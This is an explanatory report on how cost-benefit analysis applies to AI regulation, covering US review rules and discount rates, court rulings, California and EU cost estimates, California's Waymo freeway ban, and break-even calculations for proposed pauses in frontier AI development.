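The agency sends OIRA a draft rule with its analysis, publishes the proposal for public comment, revises it and sends it back to OIRA before issuing the final version. Independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, were outside this process until a February 2025 order brought them in. According to *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026), this change has long had support from both parties.

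Agencies follow a manual called Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, and in January 2025 the White House ordered a return to the version of September 2003. The two versions use different discount rates, which convert future gains and losses into today's money:

Present value = future value / (1 + discount rate)^years

Under the 2003 circular, agencies should report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects how households trade spending now for spending later, and the 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on business investment. The 2023 version used 2%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell describes the method behind that rate as almost the same as in 2003, with newer data.

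Suppose an AI safety rule prevents $1 billion of harm 30 years from now. That benefit is worth $552 million today at a discount rate of 2%, $412 million at 3% and $131 million at 7%. If the rule also delays a product, discounting hardly changes the value of the benefits lost next year, since even at 7% each dollar of them is worth 93 cents today. A high discount rate therefore counts against rules that give up benefits soon to prevent harm much later. The Office of Management and Budget's 2003 Circular A-4 lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

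Executive Order 14192, which restored the old circular, also directs agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one and to offset the new rule's cost, regardless of its benefits. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) directs agencies to use the 7% rate for this accounting. If an AI testing rule costs $200 million a year and prevents $1 billion of harm, it easily passes the test of Executive Order 12866, but the agency still has to find $200 million of savings elsewhere. Rules that mainly protect national security can be exempt, but only if they also meet the legal standard for skipping public comment, so an AI safety rule that went through the ordinary process would not normally qualify.

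Courts can also strike down a rule. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against EPA for deciding to regulate toxic emissions from power plants without considering the cost. The law required EPA to regulate if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The Court held that EPA therefore had to pay at least some attention to cost, because "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good". The Court did not require EPA to put a money value on every effect.

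EPA had estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million of benefits from cutting toxic emissions. But the same equipment would also remove soot, which raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The Court left open whether EPA could count the benefits of removing soot. An AI rule could raise the same question if, for example, tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons also caught faults that leak customers' data.

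### AI rules that need no analysis

These duties apply to federal agencies when they write rules, so they don't cover much of AI policy. If Congress sets a testing requirement, the bill gets only a CBO cost estimate. State laws are also exempt. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, state legislators introduced more than 600 AI-related bills in 2024, and fewer than 100 became law. When an AI company voluntarily lets government experts test a model, nobody has to estimate what the testing costs or prevents, because no agency has issued a rule.

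Other rules are too small to require a full cost-benefit analysis. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, describes the department's estimate that this would take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies. At $100 an hour, that would cost $500,000 a year. Industry groups called the estimate far too low, and one chief executive suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even at the top of that range, 15 companies would spend $12.2 million a year, about an eighth of the threshold for a full analysis.

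### Where AI's benefits enter

In a cost-benefit analysis of a safety rule, the benefits of AI appear on the cost side. They are forgone benefits, meaning benefits that people would have had without the rule:

Net benefit of the rule = harm avoided − compliance cost − forgone benefits

Under the Office of Management and Budget's guidance, when a rule allows an activity that was previously illegal, agencies must count the activity's value as a saving. That value is consumer surplus (what buyers would pay beyond the price) plus producer surplus (what sellers earn beyond the cost of each unit), minus fixed costs. Suppose a driverless shuttle service would sell a million rides at $9 each. Riders value a ride at $12 on average, each ride costs $6 to provide, and the company spends $2 million on a depot. Allowing the service is worth $3 million to riders and $3 million to the company, which leaves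 $4 million after subtracting the cost of the depot. By the same reasoning, a rule that bans the service costs $4 million.

A delay is harder to value. Suppose a testing rule costs developers $40 million and delays a new AI model by three months. Five million people would use the model, and each would value it at $10 a month more than the best existing tool. The tests prevent $250 million of harm.

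| What the analyst counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Compliance cost only | −$40 million |
| Compliance cost and forgone benefits | −$190 million |
| Compliance cost and harm avoided | +$210 million |
| Everything | +$60 million |

The forgone benefit is $150 million only if the delay affects just one model. If every later model is also three months late, and each is worth another $10 a month to the same people, users lose another $150 million with each new model. An analyst therefore has to know whether developers can work on the next model while they test the current one.

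Agencies usually estimate compliance costs because they can ask companies how many hours a task takes and multiply by wages. To estimate forgone benefits, they would need to know how much people would value products that don't exist yet. To estimate the harm avoided, they would need to know how often AI causes harm now and what share of that harm the rule would prevent.

### California's privacy rules

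California requires an economic assessment of its agencies' major regulations. One such assessment covers rules under the state's privacy law that require businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal information and to let people opt out when software makes important decisions about them, such as whether to offer a loan or a job. Economists from the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and from California State University estimated the cost of the rules, and Rinehart reports their figures.

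The law covers 52,326 businesses, but the economists did not know how many would be subject to the new provisions, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of the businesses and averaged the results. A risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 for each business, for an average total of $207 million in the first year. Programmers would need 240 to 360 hours per business to adapt automated decision systems, at $91.14 an hour, for an average total of $835 million. The economists expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

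These estimates cover staff time but not the value of systems that businesses give up, although the rules require a business to stop processing personal information when the risks outweigh the benefits. They also leave out the gain to a borrower who opts out and avoids a wrong automated rejection. If 500 businesses each dropped a tool that saved them $200,000 a year, they would lose $100 million a year, close to the economists' low estimate of $125 million for the yearly cost of the rules on automated decisions.

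Rinehart estimates ten-year costs of $18 billion to $28 billion for the rules on automated decisions and $4 billion to $7 billion for the risk assessments. Both totals are about ten times too high for the inputs he quotes. Without discounting, a first year of $835 million plus nine years at $250 million comes to $3.1 billion. At his 2% discount rate, the range for the rules on automated decisions is $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. The same calculation gives $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion for the risk assessments.

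His objection to the averaging is stronger. If a rule applies to every covered business, the main estimate should assume that every business complies. That assumption would raise the estimated cost of the risk assessments by about 70%. He also notes that small companies may have to hire consultants at $148 an hour instead of using their own staff.

Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For the risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year, far above the official 120, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. For the federal reporting rule, the official figure works out to 333 hours per company, and the chatbots gave 280, 380 and 1,140. These last estimates differ by a factor of four, so they are weak evidence that the official number is too low. Rinehart also cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of paperwork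 estimates, which found large errors in both directions.

### The British and European assessments

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), commissioned by the UK government, tries to estimate the loss of products to regulation. It compares no new regulation with two alternatives, a central AI regulator and changes to the rules that existing regulators enforce. The consultants modelled how each would affect the size of the British AI market through banned products, compliance costs, customers' trust and investors' uncertainty. They added the government's own costs and those of companies that build AI for internal use.

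Bans reduced the value of the market much more than any other measure. So an assessment that estimates only compliance costs may miss the largest economic cost of a rule that bans products. The consultants also found that regulation could recover part of the loss if it made customers trust AI more, though they had little evidence on how much trust would change.

They could not put a value on the harm that regulation would prevent, so they warned readers against relying on the numbers alone. Their estimate of the lost benefits is also incomplete. They measured the value of the AI market, so losing a free chatbot would barely change the estimate, however much its users valued it. They also left out the effects on research and on the productivity of companies that use AI.

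The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act focused on the cost of compliance for each system. The act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5% to 9% of the system's value. It described the gains in safety and fundamental rights but gave no monetary total for them.

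Estimates based on compliance costs per system assume that companies still build the system. Suppose a small company earns €8,000 a year from an app that checks hearing, and the app is worth €200,000 a year to its users beyond what they pay. If compliance costs €9,000 a year, the company closes the app and society loses €208,000 a year, more than 20 times the estimated cost. The error is largest where companies keep little of the value they create, which seems to be true of consumer AI.

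In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act and other digital laws, and to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. It said the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, including at least €225 million a year from simpler AI documentation for smaller companies. These figures count the compliance costs that companies would no longer pay, but they don't subtract any harm that the postponed requirements would have prevented.

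### The opportunity-cost argument and the reply

The Cato Institute argues that lawmakers should judge AI regulation by its opportunity cost. In the short run, this is the cost of running the regulation and the output lost because of it, and in the long run it is the products that never appear. Cato thinks this cost could be large because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so a rule on the models affects every industry that would use them. It cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2% to 10%.

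To estimate the cost of a particular law from those forecasts, analysts have to estimate what share of the gain the law would remove. In an economy of $32 trillion, a 2% gain is worth $640 billion a year and a 10% gain is worth $3.2 trillion. A law that removed 0.1% of the smaller gain would cost $0.64 billion a year, while one that removed 1% of the larger gain would cost $32 billion. The cost is probably not zero, but the argument gives no way to tell where in that fifty-fold range it falls.

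Supporters of regulation reply that opponents leave out the harm that rules prevent. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) argues that American agencies make bad decisions by repealing rules while ignoring some of the rules' main benefits. This doesn't refute Cato, because a rule can prevent real harm and still cost more than it is worth. Rinehart accepts that the costs of AI rules might be justified and mainly asks lawmakers to estimate them.

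Cato also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision with some protection from liability. Sandboxes would help measure both the benefits and the harms of AI systems. For example, a state could let 20 clinics use an AI system while 20 similar clinics waited, then compare the two groups to see how many patients the system helped and how many it harmed.

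### Whether a weak analysis could stop a rule on frontier AI

A rule on the most capable models would probably have benefits that are hard to estimate and costs that companies would describe in detail, so opponents could attack its cost-benefit analysis. Such attacks have seldom succeeded at OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. Agencies have withdrawn about 6% of the rules that OIRA reviewed, often for political reasons, and OIRA has formally returned fewer than 1%. Many analyses are only a few pages long, and agencies often write them after they have settled on the rule, which gives reviewers little to use against it. OIRA also works for the president, so it would probably not block a strict AI rule that the president wanted.

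Courts overturn about 30% of challenged rules, mostly for reasons other than the economics. The usual standard forbids "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. Judges have generally accepted an agency's choice of model or assumption if the agency gave a reasonable explanation.

Judges have become stricter, however. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Graham and Noe argue that the decision makes cost-benefit analysis nearly compulsory unless the law prohibits it. They list several rules that courts have overturned partly because the benefits did not reasonably relate to the costs. The most recent is a Federal Trade Commission rule on company mergers, which a Texas court struck down in 2026 after finding that it tripled the cost to companies. Graham and Noe both worked at OIRA under President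 George W. Bush and have long favoured cost-benefit analysis, but the rulings support their argument.

An AI rule would be most vulnerable in court if an agency based it on an old law with a vague word such as "appropriate" and gave no evidence of how much harm it would prevent. It would be less vulnerable if Congress had ordered the tests in a new law. Agencies that repeal rules can lose in court for the same reasons. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation, suggests that opponents could challenge rules that rely on the 2003 circular because the circular is no longer the state of the art. That challenge seems harder to win, because 3% was the standard discount rate for two decades and an agency could easily justify using it.

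### What California's ban on driverless freeway travel costs

Driverless cars allow a fuller calculation, because agencies can count crashes and the Department of Transportation publishes dollar values for injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, lost permission to use California's freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused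 no injuries or collisions.

The ban changed one company's permit, so federal rules on cost-benefit analysis did not apply. The ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If riders switch to human drivers on the freeway, the forgone safety benefit is

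Miles lost × human injury crashes per mile × share of crashes avoided × cost of an injury crash

The United States has roughly 1.7 million injury crashes a year in about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about 0.5 per million miles. The Department of Transportation values a minor injury at $42,600, a serious one at $1.49 million and a death at $14.2 million. If each crash has one victim, and of every 100 victims 94 have minor injuries, five have serious ones and one dies, the average cost of a crash is about $257,000.

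The number of freeway miles lost has to be a guess. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets. If 50,000 rides a week each included ten miles of freeway before the ban, the loss would be 500,000 miles a week, or 4 million if the ban lasts eight weeks.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes avoided per million miles (0.5 × 82%) | 0.41 |
| Safety benefit per million miles | $105,000 |
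| Miles lost in eight weeks | 4 million |
| Injury crashes that Waymo would have avoided | 1.6 |
| Forgone safety benefit | $420,000 |

The DMV's order caused only part of this cost. It covers only California, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service, and only the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County are in California. If those two had 60% of the freeway miles, the order costs about $250,000 in lost safety. The cost is lower if Waymo would have stopped in California voluntarily, which it might have done.

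The riders' lost time may be worth more than the lost safety benefit. If all 400,000 rides over the eight weeks stayed with Waymo but took 12 minutes longer on city streets, riders would lose 80,000 hours, worth $1.6 million at the HHS rate. The $420,000 would not apply in that case, because the freeway miles would not move to human drivers. If some riders stayed with Waymo and others switched to human drivers, the total would fall between the two figures.

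The ban's benefit is reduced danger to people working on the road. Preventing a death is valued at $14.2 million, so the ban is worth its cost if it has at least a 3% chance of preventing one over the eight weeks, or at least 11% if riders stay with Waymo and lose time. Nobody has published an estimate of that chance, but 3% seems plausible for a fault that kept recurring after the company had tried to fix it, and 11% less so. The DMV could also have considered a narrower rule that barred Waymo only from stretches of freeway with scheduled roadworks. If those made up 5% of the miles, the rule would cost a twentieth as much, though it wouldn't protect workers wherever the state's list of closures was out of date.

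The 82% figure may not apply to freeways. Waymo collected its data mostly on city streets, where many crashes happen at intersections or involve pedestrians. Freeways have few intersections or pedestrians, and human drivers crash less often per mile there, so a driverless car has fewer crashes to avoid. Crashes at freeway speed are also more likely to be fatal. If Waymo's cars avoid only 40% of injury crashes on freeways, the safety benefit lost to the ban falls to about $205,000. If the cars handle roadworks worse than people do, the ban could improve safety.

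Waymo could use a modest amount of freeway driving to test whether its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At the rate used here, human drivers would have about five injury crashes in 10 million miles, which Waymo would cover in 20 weeks at 500,000 miles a week. If its cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have a 4% chance of having at most one injury crash over that distance. Showing that they cause fewer deaths would take far longer. If human drivers cause one death in every 200 million freeway miles, Waymo would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. That would take 23 years at the same pace, and Waymo can't add to those miles in California while the ban is in place.

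## Judging a safety rule without a benefit estimate

Few assessments of AI rules estimate the benefits that the rules would block or delay. A critic could conclude that nobody can judge such rules at all. The argument has four steps:

1. A rule is worth adopting only if it does more good than harm.
2. The benefits that a rule blocks or delays are part of the harm it does.
3. Nobody has estimated those benefits for AI.
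4. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether a rule does more good than harm.

Most people would agree that a rule should do more good than harm, but they may disagree about whether money is the right measure. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, imagines that people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. A law requiring accessible toilets could cost more than they would pay in total and still be right, because it promotes equal opportunity and because $200 may understate how much the access improves their lives. The same could be true of an AI rule against discrimination, but this argument is less convincing for a rule against cyberattacks, which exists mainly to prevent losses.

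Blocked and delayed benefits should count against a safety rule, and they will probably matter more as AI improves. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will take over much of the testing and reporting that rules require, which would make compliance cheaper. But software cannot shorten a mandatory wait, such as a six-month period before a developer may distribute a model. The delay could then become the main drawback of a safety rule.

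Some partial estimates of the benefits exist. The surveys of chatbot users estimate the value of all AI tools together, but not how much of it a particular rule would take away. Economists can also measure a rule's effect afterwards. The same paper cites a study of the European Union's 2018 privacy law that found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and consumer surplus from apps fell by about a third. That estimate came too late to guide the European decision, but later regulators can use it as a starting point.

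The argument fails at its last step, because we can often tell which of two amounts is larger without knowing either exactly. The testing rule in the previous section cost developers $40 million and prevented $250 million of harm, so it passes as long as the forgone benefits are below $210 million. An analyst who knew only that these benefits were between $50 million and $200 million could approve the rule.

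If nobody can judge a safety rule without a benefit estimate, nobody can judge the decision to have no rule either, since that decision is right only if the benefits lost to a rule would be large enough. A government could presume that new rules are unjustified until someone shows otherwise, and Executive Order 12866 comes close to that. But the government would need a reason for that presumption other than the missing estimate.

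### Laws that limit the weighing

Congress has told some agencies to decide without comparing all the costs and benefits. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit common air pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. To do this, EPA has to know how much harm each level of pollution does. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits, although states may consider it when they choose how to meet them.

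Under a law like this, no economic gain can justify a harmful level of pollution. That is hard to apply to a pollutant such as ozone, which may do some harm at any level. EPA has to set the limit somewhere above zero, and it cannot give cost as the reason. A pollutant's health benefits can still count. In the same litigation, a lower court told EPA to consider whether ground-level ozone protects people from ultraviolet light.

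Under an AI law of this kind, a regulator would require whatever testing protected public safety and ignore the $150 million that users lose in the three-month delay. But the regulator would probably have to count patients who died while waiting for a better scan-reading system. The law would be easiest to apply to a harm that doesn't occur below a certain level of capability, if researchers could find that level.

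In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), textile companies argued that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) should have compared costs with benefits before it limited cotton dust, which damages the lungs. The Supreme Court disagreed because the law told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and the Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done". OSHA has to show that the risk is significant, that the technology to reduce it exists and that the industry as a whole can afford it.

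The Court reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it placed workers' health above every cost an industry could survive. A feasibility standard for AI would approve the three-month test if developers could afford the $40 million. The loss to users would not matter unless it threatened the developers, even if it were $15 billion instead of $150 million. Waiting would look especially feasible because it requires no new technology.

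Cost-effectiveness analysis compares rules that pursue the same goal, so the analyst doesn't have to put a value on the goal. Suppose two rules would each halve the chance of a certain cyberattack. One requires developers to spend $100 million on outside testers. The other requires them to wait three months, which costs them $5 million in paperwork and costs users $150 million in forgone benefits. An analyst who counted only compliance costs would choose the wait, but it costs $155 million in total, so the testers are the better choice. The analyst still has to estimate the benefits that each rule delays, and can't tell from this method whether either rule is worth having.

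Since 1994, the law has required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to weigh benefits before calling a business practice unfair. The FTC must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not "outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". Only the benefits of the practice count, not those of the whole product. If a chatbot company saves $2 a user by storing conversations without encryption, and each user faces a 10% chance of a breach that would cost them $50, the FTC compares the $2 saving with the $5 expected loss and doesn't need to estimate what chatbots are worth.

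This makes the test more practical for AI than a full cost-benefit analysis, but people can still disagree about the benefits. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice for offering an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Honest customers could use the same tool to draft real reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission cancelled its order against Rytr, saying that the complaint had not met the legal test and the order burdened AI innovation.

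The FTC could treat releasing an untested model as unfair. With the figures used earlier, it would win, because skipping the tests saves $190 million but causes $250 million of harm. A case based on a small chance of an enormous loss would be harder to win. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion, but a court might not accept that the release was "likely" to cause the disaster. The FTC also has to prove its case, so the unfairness test favours the company wherever evidence of harm is missing.

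### Worst cases and the value of waiting

The precautionary principle supports the opposite approach when evidence is missing. The version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Under stronger versions, a company must prove that a product is safe before selling it. A regulator then needs only a plausible threat of serious harm to keep the product off the market, and assumes that the benefits people lose by waiting are smaller or easier to recover.

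Maximin is a more exact rule for decisions where nobody knows the probabilities. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a developer has a new model that is either safe or dangerous, and a three-month test would reveal which.

| | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $10 billion gain | $300 billion loss |
| Test for three months, then decide | $9 billion gain | No gain or loss |
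| Never release | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

Maximin rules out releasing the model now, even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. It also treats testing and never releasing as equally good because their worst outcomes are the same, although testing can bring a gain of $9 billion. The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for special cases, including those in which people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, which is not true of someone waiting for a medicine that AI might discover.

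The answer also depends on which disasters the decision-maker lists. If never releasing the model would let a hostile government build a more dangerous one first, that choice also has a terrible worst outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument against halting AI development.

Even a rough estimate of the probabilities allows a better comparison. If the chance of danger is 1%, releasing now brings an expected gain of 0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $300 billion, or $6.9 billion. Testing first brings 0.99 × $9 billion, or $8.9 billion. Testing first is worth $2 billion more because the developer can still cancel the release if the test finds a danger. Economists call this the option value of waiting.

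Waiting has option value only if someone learns something useful in the meantime. If the test never detected a dangerous model, the developer would lose $1 billion of benefits and then take the same risk, so releasing immediately would be better. In this example, the test has to catch at least a third of dangerous models to justify the delay. Waiting is also worth less if the developer can reverse a release. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, and might learn more from a limited release than from waiting, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

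This approach needs more information than maximin, including the benefits of release. Its advantage for AI rules is that it ties the length of a wait to a test. If a rule lifted the wait as soon as a model passed, users would lose less than under a fixed three-month wait, and the rule would also block the release of a model that failed.

### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how large a rule's unknown benefit would have to be to justify its cost, and then considers whether a benefit that large is plausible. Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, recommends this method for benefits that agencies cannot quantify.

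One of Sunstein's examples is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, but could put a dollar value on only $265 million to $396 million of its benefits. The other benefits it cited included easier parking and sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. On most reasonable assumptions, Sunstein says, the costs exceed the benefits with a dollar value by $200 million or more. If the estimates cover one year's sales of about 16 million vehicles, the other benefits must be worth at least $12.50 a vehicle to justify the rule. Easier parking alone might be worth that much over the life of a car.

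Sunstein describes three ways to make such a judgement less arbitrary. An agency may know an upper or lower limit for the missing number without being able to estimate it. It may be able to borrow a value from a similar case, as agencies do with the value of a statistical life (VSL). Or it may know the value of preventing each harm but not how many harms a rule would prevent. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) describes a Justice Department rule to prevent rape in prisons, which cost $468.5 million a year. The department had a money value for each assault avoided but could not predict how many the rule would prevent. Dividing the cost by that value gives the number of assaults the rule would have to prevent each year for its benefits to equal its cost.

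If an agency has neither a limit nor a comparison, Sunstein recommends what he calls conditional justification. The agency states what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile and which information is missing. For most rules against AI disasters, that may be the best an agency can do at present.

### What a one-month delay would have to achieve

The surveys of AI users described earlier help estimate the cost of a rule that delays AI improvements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that consumer surplus from AI tools in the United States grew by $67 billion, from $116 billion a year in July 2025 to $183 billion a year in July 2026. If every improvement had arrived a month later, users would have lost a twelfth of that growth, or $5.6 billion, over one year.

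Suppose the delay is meant to prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm, which is about what 71,000 deaths would come to at the HHS value of a statistical life. The delay breaks even when

Cut in probability × size of the harm = benefits lost to the delay

To save as much as it costs, the delay must cut the chance of the disaster by $5.6 billion / $1 trillion, or 0.56 percentage points. If the chance was 2%, the delay would have to bring it down to 1.44%. If the chance was already less than 0.56%, even a delay that removed it completely would cost more than it saved.

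| Yearly growth in benefits | Cost of a one-month delay | Cut needed against $1 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| $6.7 billion | $0.56 billion | 0.056 points |
| $67 billion | $5.6 billion | 0.56 points |
| $670 billion | $56 billion | 5.6 points |

The weakest assumption is that new models cause the growth. If the surplus rises because more people discover tools that already exist, they lose little if the next model is delayed. All of the growth between March and July 2026 came from new users, and over the whole year higher valuations explain at most about $31 billion of the $67 billion increase. Counting only that part gives a threshold of 0.26 points. As discussed earlier, the 2025 and 2026 estimates used different highest offers. If they had used the same one, higher valuations would explain only about $9.5 billion, and the threshold would be 0.08 points.

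New models may also attract some of the new users, so these lower thresholds could be too low. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million consumers to study AI subscriptions. It finds that subscribers switch companies more often around major model releases, which suggests that at least paying users care about new models. It also finds that people increasingly regard AI services as close substitutes, so users would lose much less from a delay at one company than from a delay at all of them.

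The last row of the table is plausible if AI speeds up medical research. About three million Americans die each year. If AI discoveries would prevent 1% of those deaths, the benefit at the HHS value would be $423 billion a year, and receiving it a month late would cost $35 billion. Counting only this benefit, the delay would have to cut the chance of the disaster by 3.5 percentage points to be worth it. A survey about giving up chatbots would not measure any of this benefit.

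The cost also depends on how long the delay lasts. If AI companies catch up within a year, users lose $5.6 billion once. If every later model is also a month late, users lose about that much each year, and over five years the required cut rises to 2.8 points before discounting. The calculation works best for short delays, because nobody can expect past growth to continue unchanged for several years.

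### Proposals to slow the most capable AI

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research. The statement says society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing such work. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that safety work could keep up.

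In November, Amodei (2026) made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace development as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because of AI's benefits. In the September essay he suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he does not estimate what people would lose from a delay.

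Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on its successors. For its next model, it has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improves.

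The release pause withholds a model that already exists. The waiting period lets a company sell its new model straight away but slows research toward the next one, and the pretraining delay also postpones a future model. These last two measures affect users only later, and only to the extent that they slow progress.

Two groups have estimated that slowdown using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more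 capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Each delay is longer than one waiting period, presumably because the wait applies to every generation of models. The delays are still short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

If users' benefits slipped by the same number of days as the dangerous capabilities, the $67 billion growth rate would imply the following thresholds.

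| Measure | Estimated delay | Cost to users over a year | Cut needed against $1 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | $0.4 to $0.6 billion | 0.04 to 0.06 points |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | $6.8 billion | 0.68 points |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | $23 billion | 2.3 points |

A delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days is therefore also cheap, so its small effect does not show that it is a bad idea. It would be a bad idea if users lost the full six weeks of benefits while dangerous capabilities were delayed by only three days. That could happen if the benefits depended on the postponed model and the dangers came mainly from research that continued without it. The cost would then be $7.7 billion and the threshold 0.77 points.

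The number of days also doesn't reflect how a company uses them. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Better protection against theft can reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. But Anthropic might have fixed many of those problems without a delay, and the count doesn't measure how serious they were.

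Some critics think these measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that Claude reaches a critical level of capability only six generations after rapid self-improvement starts. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, describes a scenario in which governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. For each year that users remained behind, a one-year delay would cost them $67 billion at last year's growth rate, and would need to cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 6.7 percentage points to break even. Supporters of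 long delays are trying to prevent much larger disasters.

A company that slows down alone might also increase the danger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One commenter on the post offers a hypothetical in which development has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. With those numbers, stopping would raise the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points if it only handed the lead to the rival. An analyst has to subtract this effect from whatever the delay achieves. That is a reason to prefer a rule for the whole industry, even though users would lose more under it.

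### Guesses and zeros

Break-even analysis is easy to abuse, because nobody knows the chance of an AI disaster or how much a month of extra safety work would reduce it. Supporters and opponents of the delay can disagree about whether a cut of 0.56 percentage points is plausible, and supporters can lower the threshold to 0.056 points by raising the assumed harm from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. For the ban on Waymo's freeway driving, the threshold was a 3% chance of one road worker's death, which officials could compare with accident records. No such records exist for an AI disaster, so calculating a threshold may only make a guess look more rigorous.

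That criticism is fair, but the people deciding have to guess with or without the threshold, and stating it at least shows which guess matters. In the delay example, someone who puts the total chance of disaster at 0.1% should reject the delay at the $67 billion growth rate, however optimistic they are about the safety work. A regulator could reduce the temptation to adjust the numbers by asking several outside experts for their probabilities before telling them the threshold.

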